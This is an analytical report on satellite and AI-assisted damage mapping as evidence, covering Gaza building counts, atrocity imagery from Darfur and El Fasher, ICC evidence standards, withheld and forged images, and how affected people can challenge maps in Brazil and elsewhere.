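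The *Oman Observer*'s "Two-thirds of Gaza buildings damaged in war" reports UNOSAT's total for September 2024. The later figures come from UNOSAT's maps for July 2025 and October (UNOSAT, 2025).

| Date of images | Damaged structures, all grades | Share of all structures | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 September 2024 | 163,778 | 66% | 52,564 |
| 8 July 2025 | 192,812 | 78% | 102,067 |
| 11 October 2025 | 198,273 | 81% | 123,464 |

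Between July and October 2025 the total grew by about 5,500, while the number of destroyed structures grew by more than 21,000. Most of the newly destroyed structures must already have been counted as damaged. Scher and Van Den Hoek's map would not show this change, because it has only two categories, damaged and undamaged.

By June 2026 the share of damaged structures had barely changed, at 82%, according to the *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot* (2026) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. But Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026) reports that the number of destroyed structures had risen by 9% since the ceasefire of October 2025. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees received reports of demolitions in areas under Israeli military control, but could not verify them because it had no access.

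Even UN documents sometimes confuse damage with destruction. *Assessment of physical damage caused to buildings by the war on Gaza* (2024), by ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, states that more than half of all structures had been destroyed. But it quotes UNOSAT figures of 123,706 damaged structures, of which 34,115 were destroyed.

To estimate how many homes were lost, UNOSAT combines its damage grades with census data on the number of homes in each building, then counts a percentage of those homes as damaged. According to ESCWA, the percentages in early 2024 were 100% for destroyed buildings, 80% for severe damage and 20% for moderate damage. By July 2025, UNOSAT (2025) was using upper limits of 100% for severe damage, 50% for moderate and 20% for possible. If every structure contained one home, the change in percentages alone would raise the July 2025 figure from about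 124,000 homes to 147,000.

### Similar totals, different buildings

In early September 2024, Scher and Van Den Hoek's radar count was 175,691 buildings, only 7% above UNOSAT's total. Their count was 53% of the buildings on their list, but UNOSAT's smaller total was 66% of its own list, which must have contained about 248,000 structures. UNOSAT does not publish its building outlines, so outsiders cannot work out which differences come from the images and which from the lists.

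The choice of list can change the count considerably. ESCWA reports that the radar team's map for January 2024 showed 138,200 damaged structures, but 94,860 damaged buildings when combined with Palestinian statistics. Other methods differ more from UNOSAT's. *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage* used deep learning to count 168,170 damaged buildings by 2 March 2024, about 36% more than UNOSAT had found two days earlier.

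Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual buildings. The radar count had reached 191,263 damaged buildings by the end of October 2024. Scher and Van Den Hoek merged it with UNOSAT's September count and got just over 214,000. If the merged list counts each building once, about 141,000 were on both maps, 50,000 only on the radar map and 23,000 only on UNOSAT's. Some of the 50,000 were probably damaged after UNOSAT's last images, but the radar count grew by only about 15,600 in that time. So for tens of thousands of buildings, an owner could cite one map as proof of damage and an opponent could cite the other to dispute it.

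Neither map can reliably settle a disagreement, because nobody has checked either against a field survey. Analysts working from images taken from above also miss damage. After one earthquake, a field check found that a visual count like UNOSAT's had missed 26.8% of the damaged buildings.

Oregon State University's *Shaping maps into narratives* reports that Scher and Van Den Hoek compare their results with pictures on social media, which sometimes show that a building they suspected was damaged is intact. AIOCP's *The Integrated National Damage Assessment System* (2026) takes a more systematic approach, assessing housing in Gaza building by building. Its categories include "unstable and requires removal" and "technical committee needed". An owner deciding whether to repair a house needs this kind of information, which the satellite counts do not provide.

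### The search for bomb craters

In December 2023, *The New York Times* used AI to investigate the narrower question of whether Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in southern Gaza, where it had told civilians to go for safety. Reporters trained software to find craters in satellite images, and it flagged more than 1,600 possible ones. They checked each by eye, rejecting shadows, water towers and craters from earlier wars, and kept only craters at least 40 feet (12 metres) across. Weapons experts said usually only 2,000-pound bombs leave craters that large. The final count was 208, including some identified from drone footage.

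Only about one in eight of the software's proposals led to a published crater, although some of the others were real craters that were too small to include. The software worked well as a source of leads because people could check all of its proposals. The reporters did not search every image by hand for missed craters, so 208 is a minimum. A bomb that explodes inside a building may also leave rubble instead of a visible crater.

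The craters identify the attacker more clearly than most damage does, because only Israel was dropping bombs of that size on Gaza. They do not show what each bomb was aimed at, what the commander knew, or how many people died. An Israeli military spokesman told the newspaper that the priority was to destroy Hamas, that the army took feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and that it would look into such questions later.

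### What damage proves about an attack

Shelling, an air strike, a controlled demolition and a booby trap can all leave a similar heap of rubble. A radar map cannot distinguish between them, but it can narrow down when a building collapsed. If that happened during a fortnight when only one army controlled the area, that army probably destroyed it, but the date helps much less if both sides were shelling the street.

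Knowing who destroyed a building still does not establish a crime. The laws of war allow an army to attack a military target unless it expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Investigators therefore need evidence of what was in the building and what the attacker knew at the time. Under a stricter rule, an occupying army may destroy property in the territory it holds only when military operations make this absolutely necessary, but satellite images do not show why a building was demolished.

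Israel made this objection at the International Court of Justice, where South Africa accuses it of genocide in Gaza. In its application of December 2023, South Africa said that Israel had damaged or destroyed more than 355,000 homes. At the hearings in January 2024, Israel's lawyers replied that Hamas fought from homes, booby-trapped buildings and fired rockets that fell short inside Gaza. This is a reasonable objection to blaming every ruin on an Israeli strike, but it is a weaker explanation for the destruction of whole districts, and weaker still where Israeli forces were demolishing buildings in areas they controlled.

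The court cited more than 360,000 destroyed or damaged housing units in its order of 26 January 2024, while noting that nobody could independently verify the figures for Gaza. It took the number from OCHA, and ESCWA attributes the same total to the Palestinian housing ministry. The best-known damage figure in the case therefore appears to come from an official count of homes, not from an AI map. At that stage the court was deciding on emergency measures, for which South Africa only had to show that the rights it claimed were plausible. A final finding of genocide requires fully conclusive evidence, including proof of intent.

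UN inquiries use a lower standard. The commission of inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory needs "reasonable grounds" for its conclusions and combines satellite images with interviews, videos and official statements. In September 2025 it concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. The commission's evidence on intent included statements by Israeli leaders, which a damage map could not replace. Israel rejected the report as false. It does not cooperate with the commission, so its own records of targets, the best evidence for its defence, went largely untested.

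### Compensation for a home in Ukraine

Ukraine's housing programme, eVidnovlennia, must assess each home individually. An owner reports the damage and applies for compensation, usually through the government's Diia app. A local commission then checks the ownership records, inspects the building and writes a report. Depending on the damage, the owner can receive money for repairs or a certificate to buy another home. The owner can challenge the commission's decision in court.

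Since 2024, commissions have also been able to inspect homes remotely, using satellite or drone images, where fighting makes a visit too dangerous. These images show a particular house, and people can examine them together with the owner's documents. A national radar map would be a poor substitute, because if the commission used Dietrich and colleagues' stricter threshold as its only test, more than half of the owners of destroyed or severely damaged homes could expect a refusal.

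The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, collects claims against Russia. It opened to owners of damaged homes in April 2024. Owners apply through Diia and provide evidence of their identity, their ownership and the damage, such as photographs or an inspection report. The register's staff check whether the claim is eligible, including whether the damage happened in Ukraine on or after 24 February 2022 and resulted from Russia's invasion. The register's board then decides whether to record it.

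The register does not decide the final value of claims or pay them. In December 2025, European and other governments signed a convention to create a separate commission that would decide their value. Russia takes no part in the register and denies that it targets civilian homes, so it does not contest individual claims there. This makes the register's own checks more important, because the process has no opposing party with an interest in finding false claims.

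For owners near the front line, dated satellite images may be the only evidence that a house stood before the invasion and was in ruins afterwards. They would be sensible to save copies early, since the images may be hard to buy later.

### Withheld images

Radar flags are most useful when someone can check them against sharper images, but governments and companies can cut off access to those images. Satellite companies restricted images of Gaza in late 2023, which is one reason researchers and journalists turned to radar. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images from an American programme for several days.

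A longer restriction began in 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that American companies had withheld images of the region since April at the US government's request. In July one of them, Planet Labs, restored access to Middle East images, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) again reported US pressure on the companies.

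The US government is concerned that Iran could use the images to target American troops. This is a serious reason to delay recent images of military bases, but a weaker reason to withhold old images of a bombed school. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) argues that the restrictions also hide the results of American strikes, and that companies comply because the government is their biggest customer. Ballinger, who developed the t-test for radar images, needs sharp images to check his maps.

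UNOSAT's work is exposed to the same pressure. ESCWA lists the US State Department as the source of the commercial images behind UNOSAT's Gaza assessments in 2023 and 2024. Most of the radar studies described here use UNOSAT's labels as reference data. If those images stopped, radar mapping would continue, but researchers would have no new labels to test the maps against.

### Forged images

When independent images are scarce, the parties to a war can supply their own. In May 2026 *The Washington Post* counted at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment across 15 American military sites in the Gulf. According to Kelevitch, the newspaper's reporters started with 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite. Because Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 metres wide, this check can confirm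 that a large hangar has burned but not that its roof has a small hole.

Some images that circulated during the war were fake. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper, posted before-and-after pictures of what it described as a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Parked cars were in exactly the same places in both pictures, and researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain.

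Forgers usually supply a picture without the original file, so a court or journalist should ask for the satellite's name, the time of the image and the file from the company's archive. Free Sentinel images are easier to verify because anyone can download the same file from the European archive and repeat the analysis. A commercial image is harder to verify if the company will not sell a second copy. Such restrictions also make genuine evidence easier to dismiss as fake, because the people who could authenticate it cannot get the original.

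## Satellite evidence of atrocities in Darfur and at the International Criminal Court

Investigators could rarely visit Darfur, in western Sudan, so they have used satellite images of it since soon after war broke out there in 2003. In 2004 Amnesty International drew on a study that compared two Landsat images of 352 villages. The company behind the study, Prins Engineering, looked for changes in how much light the ground reflected and found strong signs of burning in 155 villages. In *EARTH OBSERVATION / GIS*, the company puts the method's accuracy above 98%.

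The courts have been much slower. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, did not convict anyone for crimes in Darfur until October 2025. As of July 2026, nobody had been prosecuted for crimes committed since the present war in Sudan began in April 2023, according to Capacci (2026), in *Sudan*.

### Volunteers, experts and a model

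In late 2016 Amnesty asked the public to help it find villages in Darfur, most of which are not on any map. *Witnessing atrocities* (Cornebise, Worrall and colleagues, 2018) reports that in just over three weeks, 28,600 volunteers from 147 countries put 13 million labels on 2.6 million image tiles. Each tile was about 100 metres square, so together they covered about 26,000 square kilometres, far less than the 300,000 Amnesty has given for the mapped area.

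An expert labelled 4,187 of the tiles as a check. Adding volunteers made the majority vote more precise, up to a point, but did not help it find more settlements. A majority vote misses any mud and straw hut that most volunteers fail to recognise from above, however many volunteers there are.

The volunteers' labels trained a model to find inhabited places. The model for destroyed villages learned mainly from three experts, who labelled about 11,000 tiles. They chose tiles with ruins and neighbouring tiles on similar terrain without ruins. Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* (2020) describes a later version, built with the company Element AI, which had a precision of 85% and a recall of 81% on test tiles. These scores were measured against the experts' readings of images, since nobody had visited the villages.

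The test results do not support Amnesty International's conclusion that only 15% of alerts would be false if it ran the model across Darfur. They imply that nearly half of the test tiles showed destruction, and the share in Darfur as a whole must be far lower. If 1% of Darfur's tiles showed destruction, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of undamaged tiles as it did in the test, only about one alert in sixteen would be right. The true proportion might be higher, because empty desert is easier to recognise as undamaged than the land beside a ruined village.

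The experts' labels also had no exact dates. They showed only that the destruction happened sometime from 2014 to 2016, which is too vague to connect it with a particular attack.

The model was therefore suitable for choosing which images an analyst should examine first, and its makers expected people to filter the alerts. Even this use was expensive, because sharp images of the whole of Darfur would have cost several million dollars for a single date. In 2020 Amnesty said that organisations like itself could not yet use such tools in their research. Cornebise and colleagues kept the data and code private because this material could reveal where vulnerable people lived. That was a good reason, but the secrecy means that outsiders cannot test the model.

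### What analysts saw in El Fasher

The best-known recent findings come from the Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health. The lab began monitoring the current war in 2023 with money from the US State Department. Its director told a British parliamentary committee that the lab declined further funding in January 2024 so that it could issue warnings independently (Raymond, 2026, *Written Testimony*).

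The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, on 26 October 2025 after an 18-month siege. Two days later the lab published images of reddish patches on the ground. It described objects 1.3 to 2 metres long near at least three of the patches as "consistent in dimension with human bodies", according to Middle East Eye's *Blood splatter from RSF massacres in Sudan visible from space*.

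In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, an object of that length is four to seven pixels long, too few for anyone to recognise a person, so the identification depended on other signs. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) lists the objects' size, when they appeared, and how close they were to red stains that later turned brown, as blood does. In some places, videos the RSF had posted also showed bodies.

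The lab's fuller report in December covered about 700 square kilometres. Analysts found 150 clusters of such objects in images from the first week and followed them until 28 November. By then 108 had changed in size, including 57 that had disappeared, according to Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher*. Vehicles of types the RSF uses were near at least 31 clusters. For the others, the case against the RSF depends more on its control of the city.

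Human analysts appear to have made these findings without using a trained model to detect bodies. The lab had "high confidence" that the RSF had carried out systematic mass killing, but not that every patch of disturbed earth was a mass grave. It was careful to distinguish these claims, but "high confidence" is a judgement, not a measured error rate. It would be more informative to test analysts blind on images of known killing sites mixed with images of slaughterhouses, markets and rubbish heaps.

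A mistake by social media users shows why such a test would be useful. After the lab published its findings, people searched online maps for more bodies, and a Google Earth image of Kumia, south of El Fasher, went viral as a supposed mass grave. The National's *Livestock, not mass grave* (2025) reports that the image was genuine but showed animals in March 2024. Older images showed the same discolouration before the war, according to EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*. Unlike Yale's analysts, the social media users had not checked when the objects appeared.

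The death toll is much less certain than the fact that killings took place. The December report estimated that the RSF had probably disposed of tens of thousands of bodies, but cautioned that its evidence "cannot be used to estimate the number of people who have died". In June 2026 Raymond wrote that as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered in October and November. That would be 400 deaths for every cluster, so his estimate presumably depends heavily on his other sources, which include people on the ground, Sudanese journalists and UN figures.

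The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, about 4,400 inside the city and 1,600 among people trying to flee. It used interviews with 140 victims and witnesses, according to OPB's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026). The office believes the full toll is much higher. Its count is consistent with Raymond's estimate, which covers about two months, but does not confirm it.

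### What survivors confirmed

The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 victims and witnesses and verified 25 videos. The interviewees' accounts support the lab's main findings. Before the city fell, the lab had identified more than 31 kilometres of earth walls around it, and survivors described walls with trenches more than 2.5 metres deep. They also described hundreds of bodies at the walls and killings in Daraja Oula, where the lab had reported door-to-door murders.

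Survivors could also describe bodies inside buildings, which satellite images could not show. One survivor found 150 to 200 bodies inside a university building. The mission estimates that the RSF killed more than 460 people at the Saudi Hospital, many of them in the wards. Counting only bodies visible from above would miss most of these deaths.

Some of the agreement is less independent than it looks. The UN mission cites the Yale lab to support its finding that someone later burned the bodies from the hospital. A court that counted the two reports as separate evidence on this point would be counting the same images twice.

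The mission could not inspect the sites. Sudan's government did not answer its request to visit, and the RSF did not answer its request for a meeting. There is no sign that anyone has exhumed the suspected graves. A year after the city fell, the lab found almost no civilian activity there, according to Radio Dabanga's *Yale report reveals El Fasher’s devastation a year after RSF takeover* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) includes a matching account from a resident who returned and described the city as destroyed and largely abandoned.

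### Fires in the farming villages

The lab used more automated data in a study of the villages that fed El Fasher, published with NASA's Harvest programme in March 2026. The study found that attackers had burned 41 farming communities between 31 March and 12 June 2024. Radio Dabanga's *Yale HRL* lists the evidence as heat readings from NASA's VIIRS and MODIS sensors, vegetation measurements from Sentinel-2, and high-resolution commercial images.

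NASA's software flags pixels that are much hotter than their surroundings. A flag can date a fire to within hours, but the pixels are hundreds of metres wide, so it cannot show whether huts or dry grass burned. Sharper images can show this. The vegetation measure is simple arithmetic on the light that plants reflect. The resulting map is only partly automated, and the automated part is mainly useful for finding and dating fires.

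Ten of the 41 communities burned more than once, and one burned at least seven times, which makes accidents an unlikely explanation. Afterwards, 28 of the 41 showed no visible human activity. Farmed land within two kilometres of the burned communities shrank from an average of 7.16 square kilometres to 1.25. The lab concluded with high confidence that the RSF was responsible. Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF waged starvation campaign in siege of el-Fasher* reports that the lab also inferred deliberate attacks from the pattern of damage to buildings. The loss of farmland fits a campaign of starvation, although farmers also abandon fields when fighting is nearby.

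Another project, Sudan Witness, starts from the same NASA heat data and looks for images, news reports and footage of each fire. It publishes minimum requirements for each confidence level, including how precisely the fire must be dated. This would help a court because a lawyer could check whether a finding met the requirements.

### How ICC judges weigh an image

At the ICC, judges consider an item's relevance, its probative value and any prejudice it could cause to a fair trial. A photograph of a burned village is relevant if the charges include burning that village. Its probative value depends on how reliable it is and how strongly it supports the claim it is meant to prove. An image covered in red arrows labelled "bodies" could be prejudicial if the labels persuaded judges of more than the image itself shows.

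The International Criminal Court's Rule 63(2) gives judges wide discretion over what evidence to admit and how much weight to give it, and no clear standard governs satellite images, according to Kwok in *Eyes in the Sky*. In the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, the judges held that they could admit items that looked sufficiently authentic and could decide on admissibility at the end of the trial. Deferring the decision avoids long arguments at the start, but the defence may have to spend money answering an image without knowing whether the judges will admit it.

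The first international criminal trials to use such images concerned the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. US intelligence had pictures of prisoners and of freshly dug earth, though accounts differ on whether satellites or aircraft took them. Investigators later dug at the sites and found the bodies. They have not been able to dig in El Fasher, so the case there depends more on the images.

The Al Mahdi case is a weak precedent for disputed satellite images. Ahmad Al Mahdi pleaded guilty in 2016 to attacking religious buildings in Timbuktu, Mali, and the evidence included images of a mausoleum before and after its destruction. The judges still had to check that the evidence supported his plea, but the defence had no reason to challenge the images. Videos and his own admission also connected him to the destruction, which the satellite images could not do.

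In 2012, the ICC acquitted Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui of crimes in an attack on Bogoro, a village in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because prosecutors had not proved that he commanded the militia at the time. A sharper satellite image of the village would not have proved it either. After the acquittal, the lawyer Patrick Kroker set out four limits of satellite evidence in International Justice Monitor's *Satellite Imagery as Evidence for International Crimes*. He argued that suitable images may not exist, the court relies on outside analysts, those analysts have no agreed forensic standard, and judges know little about their methods.

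In October 2025 the International Criminal Court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a leader of the Janjaweed militias, on 27 counts for crimes in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that 74 witnesses testified and that the judges found he had exercised authority and directed operations. UN Geneva (2025) describes testimony about fighters shooting at people as they fled. It is unclear whether satellite images played any part in the judgment. Maps of burned villages could have supported the witnesses' accounts of where and when attacks took place, but could not have shown who gave the orders.

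### Guidelines written before AI

The Leiden Guidelines draw on past decisions of international courts to advise lawyers on submitting digital evidence. Judges can treat a satellite image as authentic and reliable under the guidelines if an expert or another witness corroborates it. Faliq explains in *From Space to the Courtroom* that alterations do not necessarily rule an image out, and that missing information about how it was produced does not automatically reduce its weight.

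The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley first published in 2020, covers investigations that use publicly available online material. Under the protocol, investigators should plan their searches, record each step, preserve the original file and its metadata, and verify both the source and the content. Someone who finds a burned village on a public map would need to save the image and its date, not just a screenshot. These rules help a court trace where an image came from, but they do not measure how often a model misclassifies such images.

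Faliq argues that the Leiden Guidelines are no longer enough because they are based on cases from before AI. Her main example is super-resolution, in which software sharpens a blurry image but may add details that were never in the original. Element AI considered using it for Darfur, but one pixel of a free Sentinel-2 image covers as much ground as 278 pixels in the images the volunteers had used. If a hut appeared after such sharpening, the software might have added it.

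The argument is also strong for classification, but for a different reason. Classification does not alter the original image, but a judge who cannot check every label has to rely on the model's error rate. This makes a guideline that allows missing information about the method much harder to defend.

No international criminal judgment is known to have relied on a machine's classification of satellite images. Faliq described the use of AI-enhanced images in international criminal trials as a future possibility, and ESA's 2026 article found no established precedents for AI-processed images. The first court to receive a machine-made map will therefore have little guidance, but it could still apply the three existing tests and refuse to give the map much weight without a proper accuracy assessment.

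### From a burned village to a commander

Prosecutors must prove that a village burned, that someone burned it deliberately, that the attackers belonged to a particular force, and that the accused was responsible for what they did. Satellite images become less useful with each step. The heat data can date the fire and a sharp image may show vehicles, but neither can show an order given by phone.

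Images are more useful for showing scale. To prove crimes against humanity, prosecutors must show a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and 41 burned villages over ten weeks are good evidence of one. The judges can accept that such an attack took place and still acquit the accused.

Under the ICC's statute, commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order if they had effective control of the troops, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Published images could help to show that a commander knew. After the outcry over El Fasher, the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, announced an investigation into what he called violations by his soldiers. If he or another commander stood trial, prosecutors could point out that bodies kept disappearing in the following weeks. They would still need other evidence of who controlled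 the troops.

The UN mission has evidence about individual commanders. A survivor saw an RSF commander order the execution of men at the earth walls, and videos show another commander, known as Abu Lulu, killing prisoners. The mission is preparing confidential files on persons of interest that also cover command responsibility, and it may share them with courts.

In January 2026, the ICC's deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, told the UN Security Council that her office had found signs of mass killings and of attempts to hide them in mass graves. She cited video, audio and satellite evidence, according to *Sudan paramilitary used mass graves to conceal war crimes*. This was the prosecutors' assessment, and they were still working to establish individual responsibility. The Irish Times' *New evidence links Sudan attacks to top leadership, ICC says* (2026) reported that by July they had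 new evidence linking the attacks to top leaders. allAfrica's *Investigations Into El Geneina and El Fasher in Darfur 'Have Made Progress'* (2026) reported that the RSF was not cooperating. The investigation was still under way in late October.

### What the defence can obtain

ICC prosecutors must let the defence inspect the images they plan to use, along with other material important to its preparation. They must also disclose any evidence in their possession or control that suggests the accused is innocent or weakens their case. Judges enforced this duty in 2008, when they halted the trial of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga because prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents under confidentiality agreements and could not show them to the defence.

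This duty may not cover everything a defence expert needs. To test the El Fasher findings, an expert would want the earlier images of each site and the objects that analysts considered but rejected. If only the university holds that material, the prosecutors may have nothing to disclose.

At the average price of $22.50 per square kilometre, separately buying one set of images covering the lab's 700 square kilometres would cost about $15,750. Five sets, one for each week the lab followed the clusters, would cost almost $79,000. A defence team could buy images of only the disputed places, but Faliq notes that companies usually require an order of at least 25 to 50 square kilometres. The team also could not buy an image from the crucial day if no satellite took one.

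Finding an expert may be just as difficult. Much of the experience lies with UNOSAT and human rights groups that investigate atrocities. Kwok warns that the side with more money can hire better-known experts, and that experts may unconsciously read an image in favour of whoever employs them. In 2016, Russian television used drone images of a bombed Syrian school to deny an air strike, pointing out that the roof was intact and there was no crater. According to *Can satellite imagery still prove war crimes?*, an analyst at Human Rights Watch needed a week to show that the bomb had exploded above the ground.

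Protecting civilians can also conflict with testing the evidence fairly. In November 2026 the Yale lab reported that Sudan's army had bombarded residential areas in El Nahud, West Kordofan. The lab withheld the images and exact locations to protect civilians, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026). Withholding them is reasonable in a public warning while the army is approaching the city. In a later trial, the judges could let a defence expert examine the images confidentially.

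## How the person affected can challenge a map

A defendant at the International Criminal Court (ICC) can inspect the prosecution's images and respond to them before the judges reach a verdict, but hardly anyone else affected by these maps can do the same.

| Case | Who made the map, and the machine's part | Decision | In force before a hearing? | Who has to prove the point | What the person can see | Who reviews it | Known results |
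|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm embargoes, Brazil | INPE's interpreters; software overlays farm boundaries | Ban on using cleared land | Yes | Farmer, to get it lifted | Outlines online | IBAMA | No published count of mistakes |
| Farm loans, Brazil (from January 2027) | Same map, automatic overlay | Loan on hold | Yes | Farmer | Outlines and dates online | Bank for documents, INPE for the map | Of 683 contested polygons, INPE removed 17 and redated 43% |
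| Exports to the EU (from 30 December 2026) | Buyer's choice; the Commission's forest map is largely machine-made | Buyer rejects the crop | Yes | Grower, in practice | Whatever the buyer shares | The buyer | None known |
| Disaster cash, GiveDirectly | Model trained on people's labels | Which areas get an offer | No hearing | Nobody; people outside the area get no offer | An offer, or nothing | Nobody | None known |
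| Crop insurance, India | Yield models, some of them AI, usually blended with sample plots | Payment for a whole village | Yes | Farmers who doubt the yield | Often not even the method | Grievance committees; a separate procedure for insurers | None known for farmers |
| Informal settlements, Durban | Model trained on people's labels | Where the city plans services | No hearing | Nobody, formally | Household totals per settlement | Nobody | None known |
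| Forest claims, Gujarat | State institute, probably by eye | Claim rejected, sometimes a removal notice | Disputed | Claimant | Often a standard letter citing imagery | District committee, High Court | Court ordered a review of all rejections in 2013; the state reportedly did not carry it out |
| Damaged homes, Ukraine | People, on site or from images | Repair money or a housing certificate | No, inspection comes first | Owner | Unclear | Courts | None known |
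| Darfur, at the ICC | Mostly analysts; some automatic fire data | Conviction or acquittal | No | Prosecution | The prosecution's images and other disclosed material | Trial and appeal judges | No ruling on a machine-made map |

Gaza has no row because there is no documented case in which its damage maps decided an individual claim.

Trained models or other software largely produced the Commission's forest map, GiveDirectly's damage maps and Durban's building map. The people affected have no known procedure for getting any of the three corrected, whereas anyone can ask INPE to review a polygon that a person drew. The difference probably comes from how the maps are used rather than from the use of AI. These three help someone choose a supplier, a neighbourhood or a planning priority, and the law rarely treats such a choice as a decision against a particular person.

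### Grounds for a challenge

General doubts about satellites or AI are a weak basis for a challenge. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on evidence at the ICC, argues that an objection to a satellite image should be more specific than one to an anonymous video on social media. Its examples are conflicting images from the same period, doubts about enhancement, a disputed location, manipulated overlays and expert conclusions that the image does not support. The paper links this higher bar to images with a documented source, date and processing history. An agency that withholds that history should not be able to hold challengers to the higher bar.

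The best evidence that a map relies on the wrong image or date is another dated image, and the free Landsat and Sentinel archives often contain one. INPE's most common correction is to change the date, which may not settle every dispute about a clearing. If INPE changes a clearing's date from 2020 to June 2019, the farm passes the credit check, whose cut-off is 31 July 2019. It may still fail the conduct agreement for beef, which Almeida and colleagues say covers clearings since 22 July 2008.

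A map can put land in the **wrong class** when the land looks like something else, as happened with the Brazilian persimmon orchard recorded as cleared native vegetation. Photographs with a recorded location, an old high-resolution image or years of fruit sales can show what grew there. INPE and the farm research agency Embrapa also produce TerraClass, a map of how people use cleared land, including for fruit growing, but it would probably not help the orchard's owner. Cláudio Almeida, who runs INPE's monitoring programme, told a Brazilian Senate hearing that TerraClass covers land Prodes has already marked as cleared, and Prodes had missed the orchard's original clearing.

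Sources disagree about how common such errors are. In an article distributed by Agência Estado (2026), the soy industry's André Nassar calls false positives exceptional in the Amazon but repeats farm groups' claim that they are recurrent in the Cerrado savanna. INPE cites a test that found 17 errors among 697 points in natural vegetation in the Cerrado. That rate is low, but it doesn't measure the share of mapped clearings that are false, which is what a farmer with a flagged orchard needs to know.

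If a map relies on the wrong property boundary, the person affected can challenge it with a land survey or a corrected entry in the farm registry (CAR). An owner who drew a boundary 40 metres too far out, for example, could use either. Aiba (2026), a farmers' association in Bahia, advises members to look up their land on Prodes and fix errors in the CAR before they go to the bank. This costs little and avoids a dispute during the planting season.

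Someone wrongly blamed for clearing land can use a dated sale contract, a lease or a police report of a land invasion to show that someone else cleared it. In Brazil, this may protect the new owner of an embargoed farm from a fine without lifting the embargo.

If the map is correct but the farmer had a permit to clear the land, as was often the case in Tocantins, the farmer can show that the clearing was lawful by producing the permit.

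Someone can draw a conclusion from an accurate map that does not follow from it. In Khedasan, in Gujarat, an old image may have correctly shown no field, but the forest officer concluded that the villagers had lied. To challenge such a conclusion, the person affected needs evidence from outside the image, such as elders' testimony, old papers or the remains of a well.

### When the reviewer can correct only the map

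A farmer with a permit agrees with the map, and a villager who disputes the officer's conclusion may agree with it too. A reviewer who can only correct the map cannot help either of them, because the map is already accurate.

INPE's review channel has this limit, and it cannot settle who cleared the land or correct the CAR either.

A request can also fail because of how it is filed. The farmer must file a separate request for each farm and take the polygon's code from the yearly file for the right biome. INPE does not evaluate codes from the file for the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that is larger than the Amazon biome and includes much of the same land. If information is missing, INPE rejects the request by email. It answers complete requests with a technical note that gives the result.

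INPE is right not to judge permits, since a map that left out lawful clearing could not show how much vegetation Brazil has lost. But someone else must then judge them promptly. For loans, that is the bank, which has no deadline. Aiba warns that credit can be hard to get even after the farmer has handed in the documents, because of the time banks take to analyse them. Nassar writes that farmers similarly cannot get embargoes lifted even after resolving the problem, and that the state loses its incentive to act once the restriction is in place. He speaks for an industry with an interest in fewer restrictions, but his point about incentives is sound.

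A simple improvement would be for every refusal to name the map, the polygon and the body that handles each kind of objection. A farmer with a permit would then know to take it straight to the bank.

### What a serious technical challenge needs

A Brazilian court order from October 2026 is a useful guide to what an affected person can ask for. Queiroz (2026), in *Justiça manda Caixa mostrar dados de crédito rural*, reports that a farmer in Caiapônia, Goiás, asked the bank Caixa to postpone a debt after a failed harvest. Caixa reclassified the 490,800-real loan, and the farmer went to court, saying the bank had not shown its evidence for doing so.

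The court provisionally suspended the effects of the default and gave Caixa five days to produce its file. The bank must hand over the digital outline of the plot it monitored, the coordinates, the images and indices it used, with their dates, and the source of its weather data. It must also prove when and how it notified the farmer. Caixa had not fully obeyed an earlier order to produce the file.

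The order is provisional, covers one farm and does not concern deforestation. Still, the farmer needed a lawyer and two court orders to get information that the bank could have attached to its first letter.

The farmer can use such a file to check whether the bank looked at the right field in the right month. A challenger needs more than this file to test the map itself.

A person challenging a map first needs the original images, because a screenshot may not show the date or any processing. Landsat and Sentinel images are free. A sharper commercial image costs about $560 to $1,125, based on the average price that Rapach and colleagues give and the usual minimum order that Faliq gives. That minimum applies even if the disputed plot is the size of a garden, and a before-and-after pair costs twice as much.

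If a model made the map, the challenger should ask for the score it gave the plot, the threshold, and the model's version, since retraining can change the result. A score of 0.51 against a threshold of 0.50 is much weaker evidence than a score of 0.98, though a high score can also be wrong in a place unlike those in the training data. A hand-drawn map has no score, threshold or model version, so the challenger should ask which image the interpreter used, what the written instructions were, and whether a second person checked the outline.

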